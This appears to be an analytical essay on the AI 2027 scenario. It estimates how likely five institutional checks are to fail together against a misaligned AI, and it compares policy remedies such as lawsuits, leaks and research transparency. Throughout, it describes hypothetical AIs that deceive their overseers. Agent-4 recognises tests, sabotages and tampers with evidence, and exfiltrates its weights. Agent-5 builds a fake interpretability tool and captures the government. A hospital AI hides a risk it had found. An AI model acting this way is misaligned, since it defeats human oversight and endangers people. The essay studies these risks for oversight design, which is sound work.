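If each of the five checks failed half the time, independently of the others, the chance that all five failed would be 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. On these invented numbers, the political events in the scenario's race ending would be very unlikely, and a sixth such check would halve the risk.

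Engineers also worry about common-cause failure, in which one event disables several safeguards that everyone assumed would fail separately. In 2011, a single tsunami knocked out all but one of the emergency diesel generators at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Having more than a dozen didn't help much, because the same wave could reach nearly all of them.

Let *c* be the chance that a shared cause disables all five checks, and let *q* be the chance that each check fails independently when that cause is absent. Each check still fails half the time overall, so *c* + (1 − *c*) × *q* = 0.5. If *c* is 0.4, *q* is one in six, and the chance that all five fail is 0.4 + 0.6 × (1/6)⁵, or about 40 percent. That is about 13 times the chance for fully independent checks with the same individual failure rate.

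| Chance that a shared cause disables all five | Chance that each check fails otherwise | Chance that all five fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 3% |
| 10% | 44% | 12% |
| 20% | 38% | 21% |
| 40% | 17% | 40% |

If a single cause has an appreciable chance of disabling every check, it accounts for nearly all the risk that they fail together. Adding a sixth check that the same cause can disable leaves the risk at 40 percent, while adding one that it can't disable, and that fails half the time for other reasons, cuts the risk to 20 percent.

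The team wrote AI 2027 by repeatedly asking what would most plausibly happen next, which makes it hard to tell which kind of failure the scenario depicts. If five checks each had a 60 percent chance of failing, independently of the others, a story written this way would show all five failing, because failure would be the more likely result each time. The chance of all five failing would be only about 8 percent.

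Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its warnings about superintelligence, makes a similar point about dates in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*. He calls the scenario "unrealistically smooth" and compares its method to the planning fallacy, in which people underestimate how long a project will take because they imagine every step going as expected. Kokotajlo and colleagues agree, at least about the dates. They thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but their median dates were somewhat later.

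Lifland told AXRP that the team had tried to avoid a related problem. A story that always follows the most likely path will never include an extraordinary event with a 3 percent chance of happening each month, even though that event has about a 31 percent chance of happening within a year. He thinks the team probably should have included more such events. A war or a fatal accident might prompt the institutions to act or distract them, so it's hard to say whether the omission makes their failure look more or less likely. But evidence that the failures are correlated has to come from their shared causes, because a story written this way could show five failures in a row even if they were independent.

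### What the five failures have in common

| Shared cause | Which checks it weakens | Does it need a persuasive AI? |
|---|---|---|
| The silo | Press, Congress and courts, until October | No |
| Fear of China | Safety staff (through their managers), Oversight Committee, courts (through deference to the military) | No |
| The President's support for OpenBrain | Congress, courts, Oversight Committee | No |
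| Reliance on the same ambiguous evidence | All five | No, though Agent-4's sabotage helps keep it ambiguous |
| Reliance on Agent-5 | Oversight Committee from November, Congress from December, press later | It needs a trusted AI, but perhaps not a very persuasive one |

The ambiguous evidence is probably the most important shared cause of these failures, though AI 2027 doesn't present it as one. The managers, the newspaper and the committee all judge Agent-4 by a few tests that the same small team ran inside OpenBrain. Congress and a judge would have had to use them too. If the tests don't persuade a skeptical manager, they probably won't persuade a skeptical senator or judge either.

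An appendix on alignment explains why the evidence is so thin. The tests meant to tempt Agent-4 into misbehaving are shorter and simpler than its daily work, so it recognizes them and behaves. The researchers also deliberately build misaligned models and find fairly clear evidence that OpenBrain's methods wouldn't catch and correct them. Agent-4's good test results are therefore very weak evidence that it is aligned, though this doesn't show that it is misaligned. The executives should find "inconclusive" much less reassuring than they do.

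The President's support matters because much of what Congress and the courts can do depends on the executive branch. The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute a witness for contempt, the administration can ask a judge to exclude secret evidence, and the President can veto a bill. If the President changed his mind, several checks would start working again at once, but that would not quickly solve the evidence problem.

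None of these causes disables every check completely. A state attorney general doesn't work for the President, the opposition party has strong reasons to oppose him, and four members of the committee vote to stop despite their fear of China. The 40 percent in the example is therefore an illustration, and a fair estimate for the story would require guessing how often a weakened check still works.

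### How long would the secret last?

Harms doubts that information would be very siloed. In his MIRI essay, he argues that companies have to release models to attract investors and talented staff, that people in Silicon Valley love to talk about success, and that researchers change employers and chat at parties. He expects a system like Agent-2 to be more of an open secret, with competitors less than two months behind.

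He is probably right about capabilities. But the most important secret in September 2027 is that OpenBrain's own researchers suspect Agent-4, and a company has no commercial reason to publicize that. Outsiders learned about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents on the German wiki and in the Medicare portal about 14 or 15 weeks after they happened. In AI 2027, the misalignment memo reaches the Times within about a month, so on this point the story is more optimistic than what happened in 2026.

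Secrecy explains why the outside institutions start late, but not what they do afterward. From October, everyone who reads a newspaper knows the main claim, and until the end of December people still have a plausible chance of keeping control.

Harms's own forecast shows that the conclusion depends little on the silo. He rejects the silo and thinks it "very wrong" to imagine one company three months or more ahead of the rest. Yet he considers the race ending the only realistic path in the scenario and finds "wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown ending. In his version, the alarms are public but always ambiguous enough for powerful people to ignore. The public is distracted, and serious commentators call the Times story exaggerated. Kokotajlo and colleagues see a huge backlash when 20 percent of Americans name AI as the top problem, but Harms emphasizes the 80 percent who don't. Disbelief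 would be as much a shared cause of failure as secrecy, and a leak would be less likely to fix it.

### "Too slow"

By September 2027, OpenBrain is making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. At that rate, it would make about 2.4 years of progress in the 17 days that the Pentagon Papers case took. It would make about eight years of progress in the 55 days from Truman's seizure of the steel mills to the Supreme Court's ruling, and more than 110 in the more than two years it took to get Donald McGahn's testimony.

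These figures overstate how hopeless the institutions' position is. A judge doesn't have to keep up with OpenBrain's research to stop it. The order to switch off Agent-4 is the same whether the system is one year or ten years ahead of its predecessor. Progress also continues only while the copies are running, so a halt on the seventeenth day would prevent any further progress. Multiplying the weekly rate by 110 weeks would overestimate the total, because Kokotajlo and colleagues expect OpenBrain to reach the limits of Agent-4's design soon.

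The decisions that the checks need to stop, from the committee's vote in October to senior officials' first use of Agent-5 in December, happen at human speed because a person has to agree to each one. AI 2027 says that even in December humans could still probably "pull the plug" if they tried. An institution that learns of Agent-4 in mid-October has about eleven weeks, which is enough time for a hearing, a temporary court order or a budget fight, but not for a full trial or a contested law.

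Speed also hurts the checks by making their information out of date. A senator who spent October learning about Agent-4 would find in late November that OpenBrain's most important system was now Agent-5. The old test results wouldn't apply to it, and OpenBrain could truthfully say so.

It is still uncertain whether a real company will move this fast, but the evidence shifted toward the scenario in the autumn of 2026. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

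From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, putting this kind of acceleration five months ahead of AI 2027. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a result. These forecasters all now expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, by some point in 2027 a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

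A multiplier of 1.7 is still far below Agent-4's 50. If the rise from 1.7 to 50 took two years instead of one, the checks would have another year to notice, and the slower ones, such as Congress, would gain the most. But an institution that waits to see which forecast is right may not have time to act if the faster one is correct.

### Does fear of China explain November?

In August 2027, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain and has half as much computing power. Its AIs speed up its research by a factor of 10, compared with 25 at OpenBrain, so it is more likely to fall further behind than to catch up. By November the gap has grown to three months, and China's leader, frightened by Chinese safety researchers, offers to pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?"

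The executives argue against slowing down in October because China is close, and in November because it is falling behind. This makes rivalry a very dependable shared cause of failure, since no news about DeepCent would defeat the argument. But by November the President could have had a pause without giving up the lead, so fear is a poor explanation for his decision, and he seems instead to want to win.

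The fear of losing the arms race mainly affects the people who could act within days: OpenBrain's executives, the White House, and six of the ten committee members. Congress doesn't accept the arms race argument, and most of the public wants to negotiate.

Harms expects reality to be worse. He thinks China could be level with the United States or ahead by August 2027. He also doubts that Donald Trump or Xi Jinping would take misalignment as seriously as leaders do in the slowdown ending. People who have spent their lives managing other people will tend to treat an untrustworthy AI as a management problem and ask for better oversight, when they may need a fundamentally different AI. The White House does roughly this when it creates the Oversight Committee.

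### Would officials really depend on it so soon?

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the best-known reason for doubt in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. They argue that organizations adopt new methods slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. Most tools for predicting crime or child abuse still use simple, decades-old statistical methods. A tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in internal tests by its maker, the health-records company Epic, but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

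The AI Futures Project replied that the boldest users, not the most cautious, set the speed of adoption. A hospital may spend years choosing a sepsis tool, but its doctors can start using a chatbot immediately, and in one study 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In a survey of government employees, 51 percent used AI daily or several times a week. The scenario requires only three groups to adopt AI quickly: the AI companies, politicians and their staff, and the military. By mid-2025 the Pentagon had signed $800 million in contracts with four AI companies, more than a year earlier than AI 2027 had predicted.

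These numbers measure whether people use AI, not whether they trust it with decisions. An official who lets a chatbot tidy up a memo can still ignore its opinion of China. But nobody in AI 2027 formally decides to trust Agent-5 with policy either. Officials talk to it for hours a day because it helps, and each of them can start without an institution's permission. The AI Futures Project makes the stronger case about advice, but its case is weaker for anything that needs a procurement process or a new power plant.

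Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, restate the case for slowness in a form closer to their opponents' view. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and plan to study whether it can automate AI research. They still think human and organizational change will limit the pace more than capabilities will. They see existing institutions as an important source of stability, but one that needs serious reform.

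If they're right, the checks would have more time in December. A Cabinet department that took a year to approve Agent-5 would still be without it at the end of 2028. But slow organizations protect people only from things that need their approval. OpenBrain can run Agent-4 without it, and the slowness that would delay a department's adoption of Agent-5 also keeps Congress from stopping Agent-4. The most important steps in October and November take place inside one company and a ten-member committee, where little bureaucracy slows decisions.

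The two groups also disagree about how close AI is to doing research by itself. In early tests by Kapoor and colleagues, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers AI agents produced, which suggests that open-ended research is harder for AI than tasks with checkable answers. Kapoor and colleagues published these results on November 10, 2026, the same day Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts forward. Both groups plan to keep measuring, so they may know who is right before most legislatures could pass a law about it.

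### Could a typical lobbyist do it?

Kokotajlo and colleagues claim that a typical corporate lobbyist's skills would be enough for their story. They aren't sure a superintelligence could persuade an ordinary person to betray their country, but they think the story underestimates what superhuman persuasion could achieve.

For much of the plot, the claim is true because Agent-5 doesn't exist yet. The courts would be an odd target for a lobbyist anyway, since it's improper to approach a judge privately about a case.

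The Oversight Committee fits the claim best. Most of its members want to beat China and have already decided to continue, and they need somebody to give them good reasons. A competent lobbyist could supply those reasons but could not build Agent-5's fake instrument for reading an AI's thoughts. Agent-5 is like a tobacco lobbyist who also designs the equipment in every laboratory that tests cigarettes. It might need only average political skill because it has so much control over the evidence.

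Agent-5 has more access to Congress than an ordinary lobbyist, who gets half an hour with a member's staff before a lobbyist for the other side gets the same. It spends hours a day with many powerful legislators, Cabinet officials and generals simultaneously, and AI 2027 mentions no rival adviser of similar quality. Its goal is also easy, because Congress is already doing nothing effective about OpenBrain, and preserving the status quo is the simplest job for a lobbyist in Washington. Lifland told AXRP that the AIs spread through the company and the government because they are so capable, and "maybe" with a bit of persuasion as well.

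The failure of the press is harder to explain, because a lobbyist can make critics look foolish but can't stop a newspaper from printing a document it already has. Agent-5 succeeds because the alarming documents are never written, which again depends on its control of the evidence.

Ordinary political skill can't explain what happens in the story after 2027. By 2030 the AIs have captured a whole government and its media, which no lobbyist has ever done. By then they also run much of the economy and the armed forces, which gives them other ways to get what they want.

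Doubts about superhuman persuasion therefore weaken the scenario less than critics might expect. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project sees no reason for the limit to lie at the human level, just as someone who had only met the people of one village couldn't have guessed how persuasive Ronald Reagan would be. But the project can defend the events of 2027 without winning that argument, because they only require an AI that controls the evidence and gives advice that people like.

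### Would rival AIs help?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, critiqued AI 2027 in July 2025. He accepts most of the story for the sake of argument but doubts that the AI could kill everyone so easily, because people would have defenses. He wants individuals to have AIs that run on their own devices and are loyal to them, rather than everyone relying on a single dominant AI and hoping it is safe.

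Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees with Buterin about the single dominant AI, but replies that in the race ending nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. A small company might work it out in 2028, but by then OpenBrain and Agent-5 could be lobbying for rules that would put the company out of business. He challenges Buterin to write his own version of the story, saying who builds the tools that resist persuasion, and when.

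Kokotajlo would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader through the period of fastest progress. But at least one of them would need a trustworthy AI, and he expects making one would set a company back more than three months. Tom Davidson, another AI forecaster, thought even six months would be fine, because an AI that wants to take over also has to wait years for factories and other infrastructure.

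Other readers worried that the rival AIs would fail together. Lukas Finnveden, an AI researcher, pointed out that several misaligned superintelligences could cooperate against humanity and divide the gains. Abram Demski, who works on alignment, noted that even hundreds of companies would all train their AIs with similar methods on similar data. If those methods produce AIs that deceive their developers, they would probably do so at several companies at once, so five companies' models would offer much less protection than five independent checks.

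Davidson also suggested a way to catch an AI that was holding back. OpenBrain could ask it for the 50 most promising ways to defend people against a takeover, ask human experts for their own list, and be suspicious if the AI had missed a good idea. Kokotajlo replied that outside experts could also list the best ways for OpenAI to limit its own power, and they would find that the company wasn't doing most of them. Some people would call that sinister, others reasonable, and nothing would happen. Finnveden objected that OpenAI would change if the government and most of the public demanded it, and that OpenBrain has at least that much power over its own AI. Kokotajlo conceded the point for a company whose staff all distrusted Agent-5, but he had been imagining one whose leaders trust it. The experts' list would be of little use to those leaders because they wouldn't be looking for bad news.

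### A version in which the government acts

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) puts several of these ideas into a new scenario. OpenBrain now leads two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, by only a month, and competition pushes all three to release powerful models early. In late spring 2027, a NeuroMorph model updates the software that dispenses medicine in a network of hospitals. It removes a safety check to make the program faster, and four patients die. The company's logs show that the model had identified the risk but did not report it.

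The deaths set off protests in several states and lead Congress to pass a long-debated bill that requires the companies to give the Department of Energy their best models' weights for testing. The bill also provides $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI. When the memo about Agent-4 leaks in October, the government already has a legal way to examine the model.

The President then orders Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, to test each other under the department's supervision. In a week they run hundreds of tests that would have taken human researchers months to devise. Elara-3 becomes increasingly sure that Agent-4 is misaligned. But Agent-4 has tampered with its own records and draws attention to anything suspicious in Elara-3's behavior, so the human scientists still find the results ambiguous. They conclude that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned, and the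 President has it shut down.

In AI 2027, inconclusive evidence is a reason to continue. Here the White House has similar doubts but stops anyway, because it acts on the more likely explanation without waiting for proof. The second AI helps by giving officials an opinion from outside OpenBrain. That opinion isn't neutral, since Elaris competes with OpenBrain and later receives most of its computing power. A real White House would have to consider that motive, and OpenBrain's lawyers would certainly raise it.

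It's hard to say how much of this comes from having rivals. The scenario also assumes that alignment is slightly easier and the government somewhat more competent, and its main author admits being more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. Elaris has also kept its models' reasoning readable for longer than the others, which helps it produce a mostly honest model. If Demski is right about shared methods, Elara-3 could easily have been misaligned too, and the two AIs might have vouched for each other. Kokotajlo found the later events "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", although he says similar things happen quite often in his team's exercises, in which people play governments and companies.

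The shutdown also comes too late. The President orders it about a month after the memo, far sooner than most of the precedents would suggest, but by then a copy of Agent-4 has been outside OpenBrain for weeks. Agent-4 handles much of OpenBrain's cybersecurity, and it lets Chinese hackers steal the copy when the memo begins to circulate. That copy joins forces with China's leading AI, and Agent-4 later spreads its own weights across the internet. Humanity survives, but only after a deal that gives the two misaligned AIs three-quarters of everything beyond Earth.

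## Which check would be hardest for a trusted AI adviser to neutralize?

The President in that scenario can act on the memo because Congress has already given the Department of Energy a way to test Agent-4. In AI 2027 nobody has prepared anything similar, so each check must rely on the powers and information it already has. Some are much better placed than others to withstand an adviser that most senior officials trust.

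A check that is hard to neutralize is useful only if it could still stop something once powerful people rely on Agent-5. A few critics in AI 2027 never trust Agent-5, but they change nothing because nobody has to answer them.

### Five things a check needs

A check needs its own source of facts. Without one, even honest, diligent people can approve a dangerous system, as the Oversight Committee does in November.

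An effective check also needs the power to compel people to act or to stop them. The New York Times reported the Agent-4 story accurately, but OpenBrain kept using the model.

The check has to be able to act without the executive's permission, because the President supports OpenBrain. Such a check became harder to create on June 29, 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. As Caputo (2026) explains in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, the ruling ended ninety years in which Congress could stop the President from firing the heads of expert agencies at will. The President could now dismiss the members of an independent AI commission, which would otherwise be the obvious sixth check.

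A check is harder to neutralize when many people can trigger it, provided each of them can act alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 20 people independently has a 5 percent chance of deciding to act. If one person is enough, the chance that somebody acts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. If six of ten such people have to agree, the chance is about three in a million. Reporters and their sources are like the 20 people, whereas Congress is more like the ten because enough of its members have to agree before it can act.

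Finally, a check has to be able to function without the adviser. This hardly matters in October 2027, before Agent-5 exists, but it may matter most from December, when officials dread losing access to Agent-5.

| Check | Own source of facts | Power to compel or stop | Free of the executive's permission | Many separate deciders | Can work without the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | Strong: they run the tests | Weak: they can only recommend | Weak: they need security clearances | Weak: about ten people with one employer | Partial: they need weaker AIs to help read Agent-4's work |
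| Press | Partial: it depends on a source | Weak: it can't demand documents | Strong: the government can rarely block an article | Strong: one source and one outlet are enough | Partial: reporters can work without it, but more slowly |
| Congress | Partial: it can subpoena records, but others produce them | Strong: it controls laws and spending | Partial: it can hold hearings freely, but the President can veto its laws | Partial: it has 535 members, but most actions need a majority | Weak: its leaders consult Agent-5 and its staffs are small |
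| Oversight Committee | Weak: it has no staff to investigate | Strong: one vote can stop Agent-4 | Weak: its officials work for the President | Weak: ten people share the same evidence | Weak: from November, Agent-5 chooses that evidence |
| Courts | Partial: they can order evidence once somebody sues | Strong: they can bind OpenBrain and the President | Partial: the President can't fire judges, but can claim state secrets | Partial: there are hundreds of judges, but higher courts can reverse them | Strong: opposing lawyers test the evidence, and a judge can refuse AI help |

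A reader could reasonably move several of these ratings up or down a step. Adding them up would be a mistake, because strength in one column can't always make up for weakness in another. For example, doubling the number of reporters would not give the press the power to switch anything off. The courts are the only check with no weak rating, which is a better argument for them than their total score.

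### One source and a newspaper

The best argument for the press is that it needs only one brave source. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) lists scandals that came to light because employees or officers spoke up, including the My Lai massacre and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib. The possibility of a leak can also change behavior before one happens. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and colleagues), the Oversight Committee lets both political parties use its AI on equal terms, partly because of "the implicit threat of whistleblowing".

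But the newspaper relies on others to act on what it prints, and on people who know enough to leak. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that government AI systems won't blow the whistle, because their makers will design them to guard secrets. Officials may then prefer to give their most controversial work to AI. Inside OpenBrain, too, fewer employees can follow the research each month. Potential sources therefore become scarcer as the danger grows, so a leak is most valuable in October.

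The alignment researchers have the best information in the story but no authority. Their company could give them some authority by agreeing in advance that if they formally recommend that it stop using a model, it will stop until someone outside the company has reviewed the recommendation. The people who want to continue would then bear the burden of proof. This rule would also cause some expensive false alarms and give executives a reason to hire researchers who rarely raise alarms.

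### The committee and Congress

The Oversight Committee comes closer to stopping Agent-4 than any other check, and could do it in an afternoon with two more votes. But its decision depends on ten people and one body of evidence, and more power wouldn't fix that weakness. More power could even be dangerous, and a committee strong enough to control Agent-4 would itself need oversight. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that a few senior officials or project leaders with exclusive access to superhuman AI could use it to seize power, even in an established democracy.

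Congress is a better candidate because it has so many members. In December only the most powerful of the 535 can talk to Agent-5 directly, so most still work without it. House members can also get around their leaders with a discharge petition, which forces a vote on a bill once 218 members have signed. In November 2025, members used one to force a vote on releasing the Justice Department's files on Jeffrey Epstein, against the Speaker's wishes and about ten weeks after the petition began. At the same pace, a petition against Agent-4 that started in mid-October 2027 would get its 218th signature around Christmas.

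The bill would then need the Senate and the President. O'Keefe and colleagues repeat an old observation that Congress is "a 'they' not an 'it'", meaning that its members follow their parties more than any shared interest in their own powers. This makes it hard for an adviser to win over every member, but also hard for the unpersuaded members to act together.

### The case for the courts

When one side in a lawsuit presents a reassuring test result, the other side's lawyers and experts can attack it, and the judge hears both sides. Suspecting a trick is part of those lawyers' and experts' job. The Oversight Committee has a similar argument in October but not in November, when Agent-5 prepares the evidence and anyone who suspects a trick sounds like a conspiracy theorist.

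A judge also doesn't have to understand Agent-4 to be useful. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) points out that judges can check whether a government agency gave reasons and considered the whole record, even if they can't tell whether it reached the right answer. Its example is a computer model of air pollution. A court that can't tell whether the model's settings are right can still ask whether the agency validated the model and tested its performance. Similarly, a judge could ask whether anyone has tested Agent-5 with tools it didn't help to build. In November 2027 hardly anyone has, and a judge with no technical training could see why that matters.

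This kind of review applies to government agencies. OpenBrain is a private company, so a plaintiff would have to challenge the government's part in the project, such as a Defense Department decision to rely on Agent-5. Judges also don't always use their powers. Caputo quotes Justice John Paul Stevens, who admitted while the Supreme Court was considering a technical air pollution case, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

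A lawsuit also continues after people lose interest. Congress can let an investigation lapse by never scheduling the next hearing, but a judge eventually has to rule on a motion. In December 2027, when the public mood is cheerful, a courtroom may be the only place where OpenBrain still has to answer questions about Agent-4. A plaintiff could drop the case, so it helps to have several plaintiffs. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, each in its own courts, so no single attorney general could end all eight cases.

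None of this helps unless someone sues early enough to get a temporary order. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that AI will let the government act so fast that courts can only offer remedies afterward, and courts could not reverse a takeover.

### Which checks work well together

A leak and a lawsuit make the best pair of checks. The leak gives a plaintiff facts that OpenBrain would never volunteer, and a court can issue binding orders, which a newspaper can't. Neither needs the President's approval. Snowden's first document gave the American Civil Liberties Union facts it could use in court, though the misalignment memo would probably help a state more than an ordinary plaintiff.

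A leak would help a congressional committee sooner than it would help a lawsuit. The committee could question the researchers within days and demand the test results behind their memo. But its chair has to work with party leaders who start talking to Agent-5 for hours a day in December. A leak and a committee together are therefore the better check in October, while the lawsuit is better the following spring.

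AI 2027 describes a different pair of checks, the safety staff, who have good information, and the Oversight Committee, which has authority. But both groups depend on OpenBrain for their evidence, and many of their members depend on it for their jobs.

Congress could also help the courts in advance by passing a law that sets out who may sue over the dangerous use of an unreleased model and how quickly judges must decide. The plaintiff would still have to show an injury, because Congress can't waive that requirement. To be useful, the law would have to set a limit in days, because a general instruction to hurry isn't enough. The campaign finance law of 2002 required courts to expedite challenges to it, but the Supreme Court's decision came more than 20 months after the President signed it. The new law would also need the President's signature, so October 2027 would be much too late to start.

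The courts are the best-supported answer, provided a leak supplies the facts, but confidence in that answer should be moderate at most. Nobody sues in AI 2027, so the story doesn't test it, and no real court has decided a comparable case. The answer depends heavily on whether a judge would act on evidence short of proof and whether the executive would then obey. If judges would defer to generals about China, Congress would probably be harder to neutralize.

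### Before and after December 2027

The answer also depends on the month. In October nobody is taking Agent-5's advice, and the checks lack facts and time. A lawsuit is a slow way to get either. Congress is angry, the public is paying attention, and the Oversight Committee can stop Agent-4 immediately, so somebody with a week to work on the problem should use it to persuade the committee's undecided members.

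The courts' advantages matter much more from December, because the checks then have to rely on evidence that people collected before Agent-5 took control of it. A judge's order in October to preserve weekly copies of Agent-4 might be more useful in February than anything a reporter could then find out. By mid-2028, when Agent-5 is helping to run the military and the factories, even a perfect ruling would work only if someone could enforce it.

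### Publishing everything but the weights

Every check except the safety staff lacks its own reliable source of facts. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed a drastic remedy in *AI 2040: Plan A*, its plan for the United States and China to slow AI development together. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders can check their work.

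The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 transparency plan* separates the datacenters that serve customers from those used for research and training. Customers' ordinary conversations can stay private, but in the research datacenters American and Chinese monitors make sure that the companies keep logs. A closed database holds the weights, records of the models' internal activity and some of the training data, and no human can look at it directly. Another holds the code, the prompts and the models' written reasoning, and anyone can request material from it. A limit of about one megabyte per second on outgoing data makes it hard to smuggle out the weights. At that rate, a two-terabyte model would take 23 days to copy, even if nothing else used the connection. Members of the public can rent computing power inside the research datacenters and run experiments on unfinished models.

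Those experiments would change the story a great deal because outsiders could repeat the researchers' tests. A university could add noise to a copy of Agent-4 in September and publish the results. A judge could hear from experts who had run the tests themselves and didn't work for OpenBrain or its rivals.

Evaluators are currently a long way from this, even those with access inside companies. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, by a METR researcher, describes how METR prepared a report on the risk that companies will lose control of their models. METR sent the companies a questionnaire in which each question had to have an obvious connection to misalignment, which ruled out open-ended requests such as asking a company to describe its training in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. A friend of the researcher compared the process to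 inspecting a building's security without blueprints, by asking, "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?"

Openness would do less to reduce people's reliance on an AI adviser. Most of the training data would stay in the closed database, and the AI Futures Project concedes in *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A* that only AIs could audit it fully. Even the open material would be far more than a congressional office could read. If the office asked Agent-5 to read it, better facts would be available, but Agent-5 would still decide which ones to mention to Congress.

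The main objection in any Washington debate would be that China would see the research too. The AI Futures Project compares four options and gives very rough estimates of how much algorithmic progress would leak under three of them.

| Option | What outsiders would learn | Share of algorithmic progress that would leak |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all research, almost immediately | About 67% |
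| Filtered transparency | Auditors' reports, with redactions | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Very little, because researchers and auditors can't leave or send information out | About 14% |
| Ban on large-scale AI research | There would be no new research to see | Not applicable |

Total transparency leaks only about 20 percentage points more than the filtered version, because even with filtering, researchers go home at night with ideas in their heads. The AI Futures Project prefers total transparency because it fears bad regulation more than secret projects. It also expects companies to spend less on a dangerous new method if their rivals would get it immediately. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* replied that being first would still be worth a lot, and that people might use the published methods to make existing downloadable models dangerous.

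AI 2027 offers some support for openness. Before DeepCent loses its last spy, it learns the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4. In August 2027, then, Beijing knows more about the coming Agent-4 than the Senate does. Secrecy has done more to keep information from the checks than from the rival it was meant for. (Most of the people who wrote that story work for the organization that now recommends openness, so it isn't independent evidence.)

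The plan has other drawbacks. Companies that couldn't hide test results might avoid tests that could embarrass them. The METR researcher notes that the plan would wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property and give up a large part of the American lead, and expects a more limited system built on outside audits. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes between governments over what to prohibit. The AI Futures Project itself puts the chance of something like Plan A at 5 to 20 percent and says the plan could work with less openness.

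A narrower rule might give the checks much of the same benefit. Companies would have to publish their evidence on whether a model is deceiving them, but they could keep secret how they made it so capable. The two aren't always easy to separate, since a probe of a model's internal activity can reveal something about its design. Still, China would have learned very little about how to build Agent-4 from the main findings in the misalignment memo.

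### AI for Congress and the courts

The executive branch is adopting AI quickly. Caputo cites an official inventory of 3,611 uses in federal agencies, 445 of them "high-impact". O'Keefe and colleagues expect AI to strengthen the President more than the other branches, because the President is one person who can direct it toward one set of goals, which Congress can't do. Several writers therefore want to give legislators and judges better tools of their own.

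Fisher (2025) makes the most far-reaching proposal in *Liberty by Design*, which is to give Congress AI as strong as the executive's and as much computing power to run it. Congress's AIs would read everything the executive's AIs wrote, minute by minute, and Congress could quickly suspend payments for the executive's computing power if it found unconstitutional behavior.

The Constitution makes it hard for Congress to suspend Agent-5 quickly. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can't overturn an executive decision by a vote of one chamber. It has to pass a law, which the President can veto. Congress could get around this by funding the government's AI one month at a time, so that Agent-5 could stay in the Cabinet departments only if both chambers voted each month to renew the money. But an unrelated budget dispute could then shut down systems that hospitals or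 air traffic controllers had come to need.

Congress's actual plans are more modest. In March 2026 the Library of Congress asked for an extra $5.4 million for an AI platform, partly to help its researchers analyze legislative data, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026). That is about a quarter of what the Office of Technology Assessment cost each year before Congress closed it. The Institute for Law & AI's proposed research office for Congress would presumably need much more.

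Caputo proposes using AI to answer congressional staff's questions about complicated regulations, such as which assumptions a cost estimate depends on. This would help because agencies mostly control the records that Congress uses to oversee them. But he warns that an agency could slant such a tool toward its preferred outcome, and that the companies supplying it could gain leverage over the government. He recommends rights to audit the systems, enough in-house expertise to evaluate them, and the ability to switch suppliers. He adds that AI can't make legislators want to do oversight.

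For the courts, Caputo proposes that agencies keep a file on each AI system they use for important decisions, covering its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. If an agency changed a system enough to alter how it applied a rule, the agency would have to go through a new legal process. A similar requirement for any change of model would be valuable in AI 2027, where Agent-5 replaces Agent-4 within weeks, though it would not cover OpenBrain's internal work.

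Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* proposes comprehensive logs of government AI use, automatic reports of suspicious behavior to a court or congressional committee, and a clearer right for national security whistleblowers to talk to Congress. Forethought suggests putting these rules into the annual defense and intelligence bills, which Congress has to pass anyway. It takes seriously the objection that safeguards could slow the government's adoption of AI while foreign rivals press ahead. Detailed logs would also be an attractive target for foreign spies.

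All of these tools need somebody to vouch for the AI that reads the logs or briefs the judge. Fisher proposes having several independently built AIs audit one another, though AIs trained by similar methods could share the same faults. He also argues that people have to check the first trusted AI themselves, before AIs take over building their successors. That AI could then help them check the next one, and so on. In December 2027 OpenBrain still uses Agent-2 for most of its monitoring, but Agent-2 is far too weak to judge Agent-5. People would have needed to check that they could trust each model between Agent-2 and Agent-5 before moving on to the next, which would have required roughly the delay that the safety staff asked for in September.
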